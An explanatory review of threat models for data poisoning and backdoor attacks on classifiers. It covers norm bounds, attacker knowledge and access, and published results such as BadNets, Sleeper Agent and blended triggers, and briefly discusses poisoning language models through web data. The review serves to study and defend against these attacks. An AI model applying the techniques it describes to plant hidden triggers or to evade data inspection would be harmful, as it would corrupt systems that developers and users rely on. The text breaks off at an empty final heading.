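# Threat models and limits on the size of changes in data poisoning and backdoor attacks

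## What are data poisoning and backdoor attacks, and how is the size of a change measured?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor attack, in its most studied form, is a kind of data poisoning that leaves the model working normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers have carried out such attacks on models for text, audio and malware detection, but most of the work concerns image classifiers.

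A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "stop sign". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. In deployment, the classifier receives new inputs without labels. Between the two stages, developers usually test the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training.

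The crudest form of poisoning, label flipping, needs no trigger. The attacker gives some training examples wrong labels and leaves the images unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. A developer who tests the logistic regression model on clean images has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

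Other triggerless attacks target one particular test image and barely change overall accuracy. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish. They built it by retraining only the last layer of a large pretrained network, on 900 images of each class. To make the classifier label a chosen fish photograph "dog", they slightly altered a dog photograph so that the network's internal representation of it resembled that of the fish, and added it to the training set under its correct label. Retraining shifted the boundary between the classes to keep the altered dog on the dog side, and the fish ended up there too. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image. Overall accuracy dropped by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

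That perfect score was partly due to the setup. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, later gave the method a standardised test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. With 25 altered images in a training set of 2,500, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials, even though the attacker knew the network that the victim would reuse.

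In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the input at test time. The classic example is a small patch on an image. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and checks the result on private test images. Acting as a dishonest firm, they added copies of MNIST digits to the training data, with a bright mark in the bottom right corner and the wrong label. In one version the mark was a single pixel, and they ran this attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest model's. On images with the mark, the model failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

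In the same paper, Gu and colleagues also tested traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. Their models classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues remarked that their digit attack worked even when marked images made up only 10% of the training set, but later experiments needed far fewer. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, put a 3×3 patch on 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (50 out of 50,000). Averaged over ten attacked models, the patch produced the attacker's label 99.92% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 91.59%, compared with 91.61% for untampered models. The attack also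 works on models other than neural networks. Khan and Abusaqer used a 3×3 white square against three much simpler types of classifier and got success rates between 96.67% and 100%, although they altered at least 5% of the training images.

### The formal setup

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers all these patch attacks. The attacker starts with a clean training set S and a budget α, which caps the poisoning rate (the fraction of the training set that the attacker alters). The attack then has three steps.

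1. The attacker splits S into a part to poison, S_P, and a part to leave clean, S_C. The poisoned part can hold at most α|S| examples.
2. The attacker picks a trigger function τ, which takes an example (an image together with its label) and returns an altered one. A typical τ pastes a fixed pattern into the image and sets the label to the target label, the output that the attacker wants.
3. The altered examples P = τ(S_P) replace S_P, and the victim trains on S_C ∪ P.

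In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as class 0. Here α is 0.01, S_P contains the 500 altered images, and S_C contains the other 49,500.

To say when such an attack succeeds, they write Perf(S → S′) for the average performance, on a set of examples S′, of a model trained on S. The attacker wants two things:

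- Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large. Because τ also changes the labels, good "performance" on triggered examples means agreement with the attacker.
- Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′). On clean examples, the poisoned model does about as well as an honest one.

Khaddaj and colleagues call the second property "imperceptibility", a word that invites misreading. It concerns the model's scores and has no bearing on whether a person could see the trigger. A bright red square qualifies. (They go on to argue that, without assumptions about the data, triggers are indistinguishable from ordinary features.)

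In experiments the two properties turn into two percentages. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) is one of many papers to define them as probabilities. Write ŷ(x) for the label that the model gives to image x, y for the true label, t for the target label and τ(x) for the image with the trigger added. Then, in the form used by *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*:

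- clean accuracy = P[ŷ(x) = y]
- attack success rate = P[ŷ(τ(x)) = t], taken only over images with y ≠ t

The restriction in the second line prevents correct classifications from being counted as successful attacks. If a tenth of the test images are dogs and the target label is "dog", a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger will still label a tenth of the triggered images "dog". Without the restriction, it would appear to have a 10% attack success rate. Khan and Abusaqer likewise stamp their white square only on test images from outside the target class.

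Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) writes y for a training example's original label and ỹ for its label after poisoning. A dirty-label attack typically sets ỹ = t, while a clean-label attack keeps ỹ = y. The red square and the marked digits are dirty-label attacks, since someone looking through the training set would find a horse labelled "dog". Shafahi and colleagues' altered dog photograph is a clean-label poison.

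A clean-label backdoor, which leaves every label unchanged, is harder to plant. If an attacker only adds a patch to images that already belong to the target class, training does little to make the model rely on the patch, because a patched dog is still easy to recognise as a dog. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, therefore also altered the images to make them harder to classify, and kept the alterations small so that the labels would still look right. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks, and that most evaluations used simple, visible patches.

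### Measuring the size of a change

The budget α limits how many training examples the attacker may alter, but not how much τ may change each one. Changing a single pixel of an image counts the same toward α as replacing the whole image. Limiting the size of each change requires a way to measure the distance between two images.

A 32×32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files commonly store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves a list of 3,072 differences, δ₁, δ₂ and so on. A norm condenses that list into a single number. Four are in common use:

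- ℓ0 is the number of differences that are not zero.
- ℓ1 is the sum of their absolute values, Σ|δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(Σδᵢ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference, max|δᵢ|.

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every difference leaves it unchanged, but everyone calls it one.)

A norm bound, usually written ε, is the largest change, measured by the chosen norm, that the attacker may make to one example. Image files store each colour value on a scale of 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their dog-and-fish attack under a bound of 2 steps and still succeeded every time. Abad and colleagues instead use ε for the poisoning rate.

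The table compares a patch with a faint change to the whole image. The patch turns 3×3 pixels from black to white, which changes 27 values by 1 each. The faint change shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255. The last row shows a trigger that Yang and colleagues used, which shifts one pixel by 75/255 in all three colours.

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, black to white | 27 | 27 | ≈ 5.2 | 1 |
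| Every value moved by 8/255 | 3,072 | ≈ 96 | ≈ 1.7 | ≈ 0.03 |
| One pixel moved by 75/255 | 3 | ≈ 0.9 | ≈ 0.5 | ≈ 0.3 |

The patch is smaller than the change to the whole image under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and under ℓ∞ it is as large as a change can be. The rankings differ because each norm weighs a few big differences against many small ones in its own way. Squaring gives the big differences more weight, so an attacker would have to move every value in the image by about 24/255 to match the patch in ℓ2, but only by a little over 2/255 to match it in ℓ1. The single pixel is smaller than the patch on every measure, yet an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 rules it out and permits the change to the whole image.

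The figures for the patch are a worst case because they assume that white replaces black. The same white square would change a pale background much less, and a white one not at all. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used in the MNIST digits was always dark, so those images come close to the worst case. They are greyscale, with one value per pixel, so a 3×3 white square on black has an ℓ0 of 9 and an ℓ2 of 3. Some authors count pixels instead of colour values, which would make the ℓ0 of the patch in the table 9 as well.

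The ℓ2 size of a change also depends on the image's resolution. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ of about 0.03 on an image of any size, but the ℓ2 grows with the square root of the number of values. It is about 1.7 on a 32×32 colour image and about 12 on a 224×224 one, a common size for larger classifiers. An ℓ2 bound that is loose for small images can therefore be very strict for large ones.

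Describing an attack's changes as "small" is therefore imprecise, and published attacks have not followed a common standard. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original CIFAR-10 tests of four well-known methods. The tightest ℓ∞ bounds in three of the original papers were 8/255, 16/255 and 25.5/255. The fourth method, by Shafahi and colleagues, penalized large ℓ2 distances but set no maximum. A threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, has to specify the norm and the bound as well as the poisoning rate.

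## What can the attacker know and control?

Limits on the number and size of changes are hard to interpret without the rest of the threat model. The firm that trains a model can easily make slight changes to 50 training images, but someone who only uses the model may have no way to do so.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want one particular mistake, such as the fish labelled "dog" in Shafahi and colleagues' attack. Others want errors on a whole group of inputs. In the "subpopulation" attacks described in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025), the attacker picks a group whose members share some features, and the errors spread to members the attacker has never seen. Most backdoor attackers want their trigger to work on any input, but the trigger of a source-specific backdoor, as Abad and colleagues use the term, works only on inputs from one class.

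The attacker's broadest goal is to make the model fail in general, which security researchers call an attack on availability. In an early example from 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter by training it on spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, which made the filter block more legitimate messages. Developers can usually detect such damage because it lowers the accuracy they already monitor.

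The attacker's goal also affects whether poisoning is worthwhile. Someone who can alter the test input may be able to fool the model with an adversarial example, without changing the training data. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a software developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer cannot edit that app but may be able to get other apps into the detector's training set. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

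### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually sort attackers' knowledge into three levels. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, between these two levels.

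Few real attackers have white-box knowledge. Researchers assume it anyway because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one with the same powers. Full knowledge includes knowing which defence the developer uses, and an "adaptive" attacker designs the attack around that defence. Only about 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered such an attacker.

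Suciu and colleagues thought that the three levels were too coarse. Earlier papers had used "black box" both for an attacker who knew every feature the model used and for one who had only the raw data. Real systems also mix public and secret parts. A commercial malware detector might have a well-known architecture, private training data, and a combination of known features and undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation score. Their framework, FAIL, therefore describes an attacker along four dimensions:

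- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and the trained model.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can modify.

An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge has to build a substitute model, design the attack on it and hope that the attack carries over to the real one. To test how missing knowledge affects an attack, Suciu and colleagues attacked an MNIST digit classifier with adversarial examples. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. They then cropped a three-pixel frame from the attacker's copies of the images, which hid 32% of the pixels. The attacks still seemed to work on the attacker's own model, but very few worked on the victim's.

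Leverage describes what an attacker can control rather than what they know, and that control can be narrow. Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack called StingRay and tried it on four systems. One of these used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit. An attacker could change the features computed from tweets by flooding Twitter with posts about a vulnerability, but could not edit the databases, add a new vulnerability to the training set or stop other people from tweeting.

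### What the attacker can reach

The next table gives a plausible attacker for each kind of access.

| Access | Plausible attacker | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Someone who posts images on a site that a developer scrapes | The labels, if the developer assigns them |
| Labels | A contractor hired to label images | The images themselves |
| Training process | An outside firm hired to train the model | The customer's private test images |
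| Weights | Someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to download | The data that users later add to adapt the model |
| Test inputs | Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign | Everything inside the model |

An attacker can have several kinds of access. The dishonest training firm that Gu and colleagues imagined controls the data, labels and weights, but still needs someone to present the trigger once the customer starts using the model.

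NIST lists six attacker "capabilities". Five are control over the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code (including third-party libraries), and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels. It fits malware detection well, because anyone can submit a file to the services that collect samples, but antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious.

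An attacker who doesn't control the labels still needs the poisoned samples to receive the intended ones. Suciu and colleagues tested whether this was feasible by building Android apps for StingRay and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on each file. They added to harmless apps about ten features from the malicious app they wanted the detector to miss. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% were also rated harmless.

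Abad and colleagues use the same terms as NIST (white-box, grey-box and black-box), but their levels combine knowledge with control. Their example of a white-box attacker is someone who trains a backdoored model and releases it to the public. A grey-box attacker can insert examples into part of the training data but has no control over the model or the training. A black-box attacker might put stickers on stop signs, hoping that photographs of them end up in a training set.

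It is unclear from the term "white-box" alone whether an attacker can change the model's weights or only knows them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes a white-box attacker who knows the training data, the model's starting parameters and the order in which training uses the examples, but who can alter only a fixed number of examples. Under Abad and colleagues' definitions, this attacker is grey-box.

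*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, criticizes the NIST taxonomy for its complexity and points out that model poisoning appears there under three separate identifiers. It merges five of NIST's poisoning categories, including backdoors and clean-label attacks, into one called "data poisoning". The merged category may be easier to use for security staff who need an overview, but it no longer separates attackers who can change labels from those who cannot.

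### Four limits in one threat model

NIST's attacker capabilities and the access levels of Abad and colleagues do not include the size of a change. FAIL's leverage dimension covers which features an attacker can modify, but not by how much. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) puts the size limits into a "threat vector" with four entries, (m_p, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te).

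Suppose the clean training set consists of inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the model will later classify a test input x_te. The attacker may replace these with altered versions xᵢ′, yᵢ′ and x_te′. Let I be the set of training examples that the attacker alters in any way. Four constraints apply:

1. The number of altered examples, |I|, is at most m_p.
2. For every example in I, the distance between xᵢ and xᵢ′ is at most ε_f.
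3. For every example in I, the distance between yᵢ and yᵢ′ is at most ε_l.
4. The distance between x_te and x_te′ is at most ε_te.

The distance between inputs is usually one of the norms. For labels, the usual distance is 0 if the label is unchanged and 1 otherwise, so ε_l = 0 means a clean-label attack and ε_l = 1 lets the attacker pick any label. The entry m_p is the earlier budget α expressed as a count, α|S|.

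Yang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, which puts a 3×3 patch on 50 training images, fits within m_p = 50, ε_f = 27, ε_l = 1 and ε_te = 27 under the ℓ0 norm. Setting some of these parameters to zero gives other familiar attacks. If ε_te = 0, there is no trigger. If ε_f = 0 as well, the attacker can only flip labels. If instead m_p = 0, the training data is untouched and the attack is an adversarial example.

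The next table places seven poisoning attacks on the four axes, with an adversarial example for comparison. In the blended attack (2017), the attacker overlays a pattern on the image instead of pasting in a patch.

| Attack | Altered examples (m_p) | Change to each training input (ε_f) | Label change (ε_l) | Change to the test input (ε_te) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (Khan and Abusaqer) | 20% of the training set | 0 | 1 | 0 |
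| Altered dog photograph (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1 image | 2/255 in ℓ∞, in the bounded version | 0 | 0 |
| StingRay on Android malware (Suciu and colleagues) | Up to 425 apps, about 0.5% | About 10 added features | 0 | 0 |
| Marked digits (Gu and colleagues) | 10% was enough | 1 pixel in the simplest version | 1 | Same mark |
| 3×3 patch (Yang and colleagues) | 50 images, 0.1% | Up to 27 in ℓ0 | 1 | Same patch |
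| Blended pattern (as tested by Abad and colleagues) | 0.5% to 20% | An overlaid pattern | 1 | Same pattern |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner, Tsipras and Madry) | Part of the target class | A patch plus a small change that makes the image harder to classify | 0 | The patch |
| Adversarial example | 0 | 0 | 0 | Small |

Several rows fit only approximately. Rose and Oprea's attacker can replace training examples but cannot add or delete any, whereas Shafahi and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and StingRay add new ones.

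Percentages also depend on what the researcher counts. NIST describes StingRay as requiring control of a large fraction of the training set, which is hard to reconcile with 0.5% of the malware data. The description fits the image version better. Suciu and colleagues updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or 32 were poisoned. They capped the poison at 64 images in total, a tiny share of CIFAR-10, but it could make up half or all of a batch.

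The four limits can also constrain one another. An attacker who cannot change labels and works only with existing images of the target class cannot alter more images than that class contains. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 equal classes, that is 1% of the training set. When Abad and colleagues tried to compare a clean-label backdoor with dirty-label attacks at the same poisoning rates, they could not match the rates on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, even by poisoning an entire class.

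The vector has no entry for knowledge because Rose and Oprea use it to prove guarantees, and a guarantee has to hold for every change within the limits, whether or not a real attacker could find it. For the same reason, the vector covers more than typical backdoor attacks, in which the attacker fixes one trigger in advance. The fourth constraint allows a different change for each test input. The vector leaves out attackers who edit the weights or the training code, so a guarantee for m_p = 50 does not protect someone who downloads a model from a dishonest publisher.

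### Bounded changes and free replacement

A finite ε_f forces the attacker to start from an existing training example and stay close to it. Many real attackers don't start from an existing example. For instance, someone who uploads pictures to a website can upload whatever they like.

Sosnin and colleagues define a separate threat model for each situation. In both, the attacker may alter at most n training examples. Write sᵢ = 1 if the attacker alters example i, and sᵢ = 0 otherwise. With bounded changes, each feature of the altered example x̃ᵢ must satisfy

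xᵢ − ε·sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε·sᵢ.

With free replacement, the condition is

xᵢ·(1 − sᵢ) + L·sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ·(1 − sᵢ) + U·sᵢ,

where L and U are the lowest and highest values that the feature can take. If sᵢ = 0, both conditions force x̃ᵢ to equal xᵢ. If sᵢ = 1, the first leaves a window of width 2ε around the original value, while the original drops out of the second altogether and the attacker can choose anything between L and U. For image data on a 0-to-1 scale, an ε of 8/255 gives a window about 0.06 wide, compared with the full range of 1.

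The bounded model has a separate limit, ν, on label changes. Sosnin and colleagues obtain clean-label attacks by setting ν = 0 and label flipping by setting ε = 0. In the free-replacement model, the attacker may also choose new labels.

If the range from L to U covers all valid inputs, every bounded attack is also a free replacement. A guarantee against 50 free replacements therefore also protects against 50 bounded changes, but it is harder to obtain. Free replacement is also the usual assumption for text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples in any way.

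Norm bounds are still useful because an attacker may choose to keep changes small. Suciu and colleagues distinguish "budget" constraints, which come from limited resources, from "defense" constraints, which an attacker accepts to get past existing defences. A cap on the number of poisoned examples is often a budget constraint, since fake accounts and posts cost money. The limit on how much StingRay alters each example is a defence constraint. A stranger who uploads photographs could ignore the bound ε_f, but someone might then notice the photographs or give them a different label.

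### Which assumptions match real systems?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared researchers' assumptions with survey answers from 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The survey ran from April to July 2023, so the answers may have changed since. The respondents were volunteers, and about three-quarters of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe.

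Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data directly, while 71.6% said it was not accessible. Just 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and the test inputs, as a backdoor attacker must. Outsiders can still plant material in a closed dataset through the public sources it draws on. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources, and 47.1% took none.

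Grosse and colleagues judged that most poisoning research gave the attacker control of too much data. They relied on an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers, 20 of which altered between 10% and 30% of the training set, while the other 12 altered less. In their own survey, 30.3% of respondents used no public data and another 20.4% used less than 10%. The share of public data limits how much an outsider could alter through public sources, and a real attacker would control only part of it.

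Attacks that need very few examples weaken this objection. The most common poisoning rates in the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed were 1% and 5%, and the 3×3 patch worked at 0.1%. If a company takes 2% of its data from the web, an outsider who needs to poison 10% of the data will fail, but one who needs to poison only 50 images might succeed.

The survey gives stronger support to threat models with a dishonest model publisher, who needs no access to the company's data. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, a setting that 12 of the 32 backdoor papers had studied. White-box knowledge was much less common among outsiders. Of the respondents, 75.5% said their model was not accessible, and 7.7% said it was public.

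None of this measures how often attacks happen. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners a year earlier and found some reports of real poisoning and altered test inputs. Respondents were more worried about ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen computing resources.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers can reach the training data of large language models. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) questions this, since developers clean the data carefully and can protect it with access controls and encryption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that attackers could use public web pages, which developers collect for the main stage of training, or the outside contractors who supply data for later stages. Access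 controls guard a dataset after its collection, so they do little against text that was already malicious when the developer downloaded it. Cleaning might remove some of that text, but only if the developer can recognise it.

One way to avoid unrealistic assumptions is to start from a particular person. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a risk-assessment tool in which a system's owner names a threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outside attacker. The owner then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the conditions for an attack hold for that actor, including how easily the actor could manipulate the model's inputs. The tool combines these ratings with success rates from published attacks and the harm a successful attack would cause. An employee and a customer can therefore pose different risks to the same system, even with the same attack.

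## Which change is limited, the poisoned training data or the trigger?

In Rose and Oprea's notation, ε_f limits a backdoor attacker's changes to the training examples and ε_te limits the changes to the test inputs. Many papers quote a single ε or call an attack "norm-bounded", which can mean that the limit applies only to the poisoned training images, only to the trigger, or to both.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, state the attacker's problem in a form that keeps the two changes apart. Let xᵢ be the training images and yᵢ their labels, δᵢ the poison perturbation added to image i, p the trigger and y_t the target label. F(x; θ) is the output of a model with parameters θ, and the loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from a given label. The attacker chooses the perturbations δ to minimise

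E[ L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), y_t) ],

where θ(δ) are the parameters that minimise the victim's training loss,

Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The first expression averages over the test images under attack and contains the trigger. The second describes training and contains the poison perturbations. A rule such as ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε limits only the poison perturbations. Limiting the trigger requires a separate rule, ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε_te, which Souri and colleagues did not impose.

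### A visible patch in both phases

Gu and colleagues pasted the same mark onto training images and test images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, write this operation as

s̃ = s ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m,

where s is the original image, p the patch, and m a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The mask fixes how many pixels change, but nothing restricts how much each one changes. The wrong labels and the visible patch can both give the poisoned images away, and the patch also reveals the trigger.

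### A limit on the poison only

Saha and colleagues designed an attack without either giveaway. Their poisoned images have correct labels, and none of them contains the patch. Starting from a photograph t of the target class and a patched photograph s̃ of another class, the attacker looks for an image z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where f is the internal representation that a pretrained network computes. With ε set to 16 steps out of 255, z still looks like t to a person, but the network represents it much like the patched photograph. Shafahi and colleagues had used the same idea to make a dog resemble one particular fish. A backdoor has to work on photographs that the attacker has never seen, so Saha and colleagues matched a whole set of poisons to many source photographs, with the patch in random places.

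The patch had no norm bound. It measured 30×30 pixels on a 224×224 image, less than 2% of the area, and could have any colours. In tests with two-class classifiers, it cut accuracy on source-class images from 98% to 40%. Saha and colleagues deliberately left the trigger unbounded, arguing that at test time an attacker cares more about how easy the trigger is to apply than about whether someone can see it. An attacker can apply a patch as a sticker, whereas adding a faint pattern over the whole image requires control of nearly every pixel.

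Their victim retrained only the last layer of a network that the attacker knew. Souri and colleagues kept the same two limits but attacked models trained from scratch. Calculating exactly how each perturbation would affect a full training run is infeasible, so they used an approximation called gradient matching. During training, each image changes the model's parameters in some direction. The attacker adjusts the poisons until the combined change they cause, measured on a substitute model, is in the same direction as the change that would make the model misclassify patched images.

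With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned and changes to those images limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against a model with the same architecture as the substitute. With a limit of 8/255, it succeeded 37% of the time. The trigger patch had no limit in either test, so the tighter limit weakened only the poisons.

The clean-label backdoor of Turner, Tsipras and Madry fits this category only partly, because its norm bound covers just one part of the poison, the change that makes each image harder to classify:

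x_adv = the image x′ with the highest loss L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

They then added the trigger, which the limit did not cover. They preferred an ℓ2 limit of 300 with colour values from 0 to 255, or about 1.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the same scale, adding a black-and-white 3×3 patch to a mid-grey background is a change with an ℓ2 of about 2.6, so the change from the trigger can be more than twice as large as the change the limit allows.

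Turner and colleagues also tried a version with no norm bound. They used a generative model, a network that produces images from lists of numbers, and moved each poisoned image's list 20% of the way towards the list for an image from another class. They chose both this percentage and the ℓ2 limit by inspecting the altered images.

### A faint trigger in training, a strong one at test time

An attacker may expect someone to inspect the training data but not the test inputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, exploited this difference with blended triggers. Given an image x and a pattern k, such as a cartoon or a pair of glasses, the blended image is

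αk + (1 − α)x.

The blend ratio α runs from 0 (no pattern) to 1 (only the pattern), and the attacker can use different values for training and testing. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses into faces at α = 0.2 and added 57 of these images, labeled with the wrong name, to a training set of about 600,000. At test time they used the sunglasses at full strength, and the face recognition model gave the attacker's chosen name more than 90% of the time.

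A blend ratio also sets a norm bound. Blending a pattern k into an image x at ratio α changes each colour value by α(k − x), which is at most α in size on the 0-to-1 scale. A ratio of 0.2 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ change of at most 51/255. To guarantee at most 16/255 for every pattern and image, the attacker would need a ratio of about 0.06.

Turner and colleagues similarly made their patch fainter in the training images, darkening or lightening pixels by 16 steps instead of replacing them with black and white. For every target class in which this faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full black-and-white patch almost always succeeded.

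More recent attacks make the difference in strength between training and test time adjustable. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed pattern that alternately lightens and darkens neighbouring pixels, with strength α in training and γα at test time, where γ is at least 1. It takes this practice from *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack that works on test images from any class and needs only example images of the target class. The next table gives some of *Checkerboard*'s results on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and on 100 classes of ImageNet with 520.

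| Dataset | Strength in training | Strength at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 37.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 10/255 | 95.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 99.76% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 12/255 | 12/255 | 50.34% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 12/255 | 24/255 | 89.21% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 16/255 | 16/255 | 83.76% |
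| ImageNet (100 classes) | 16/255 | 24/255 | 98.14% |

On CIFAR-10, with a test-time strength of 10/255, the attack worked equally well whether the training images carried the pattern at 4/255 or 10/255. Training strength mattered more on ImageNet, where raising it from 12/255 to 16/255 added about nine percentage points at the same test-time strength. Yang, Huang and colleagues list results with γ = 1.5 under "norm-bounded attacks", but the bound in that comparison applies to the training images, and the triggers are 1.5 times as strong as that bound.

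The trigger's content can also differ between training and test time. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a trigger with three parts, but each poisoned training image showed only one of them, picked at random.

### A limit in both phases

The strictest arrangement applies the same limit to the poison and the trigger. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compute a separate perturbation P(x) for each image x, with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 16/255 in most of their experiments. They add these perturbations to some training images of the target class, and later to any test image they want the model to misclassify.

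As in other clean-label backdoors, the poisoned images all belong to the target class, so nothing in training directly teaches the model to choose that class when the trigger appears on, say, a truck. Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the trigger fails, which is low if the model fits the poisoned data well and P(x) meets three conditions:

1. It works as an adversarial perturbation against a model trained on clean data, so it hides the image's ordinary features.
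2. It looks similar from one image to the next.
3. It is a "shortcut", meaning that a very simple rule can separate images with the perturbation from images without it.

The attack follows these conditions. It adds adversarial noise to most of each image, and in the top left corner it adds a shortcut pattern that varies little between images.

In 2021, Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, also limited both phases, but assumed a much more powerful attacker, who trains the model and delivers it to a customer. The attacker trains a second network, g, alongside the classifier. It produces the noise for each image:

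T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε for every x.

The two networks learn together, so the classifier and the noise adapt to each other. Doan and colleagues found that people usually could not see a difference when ε was below 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255.

### A limit on the trigger only

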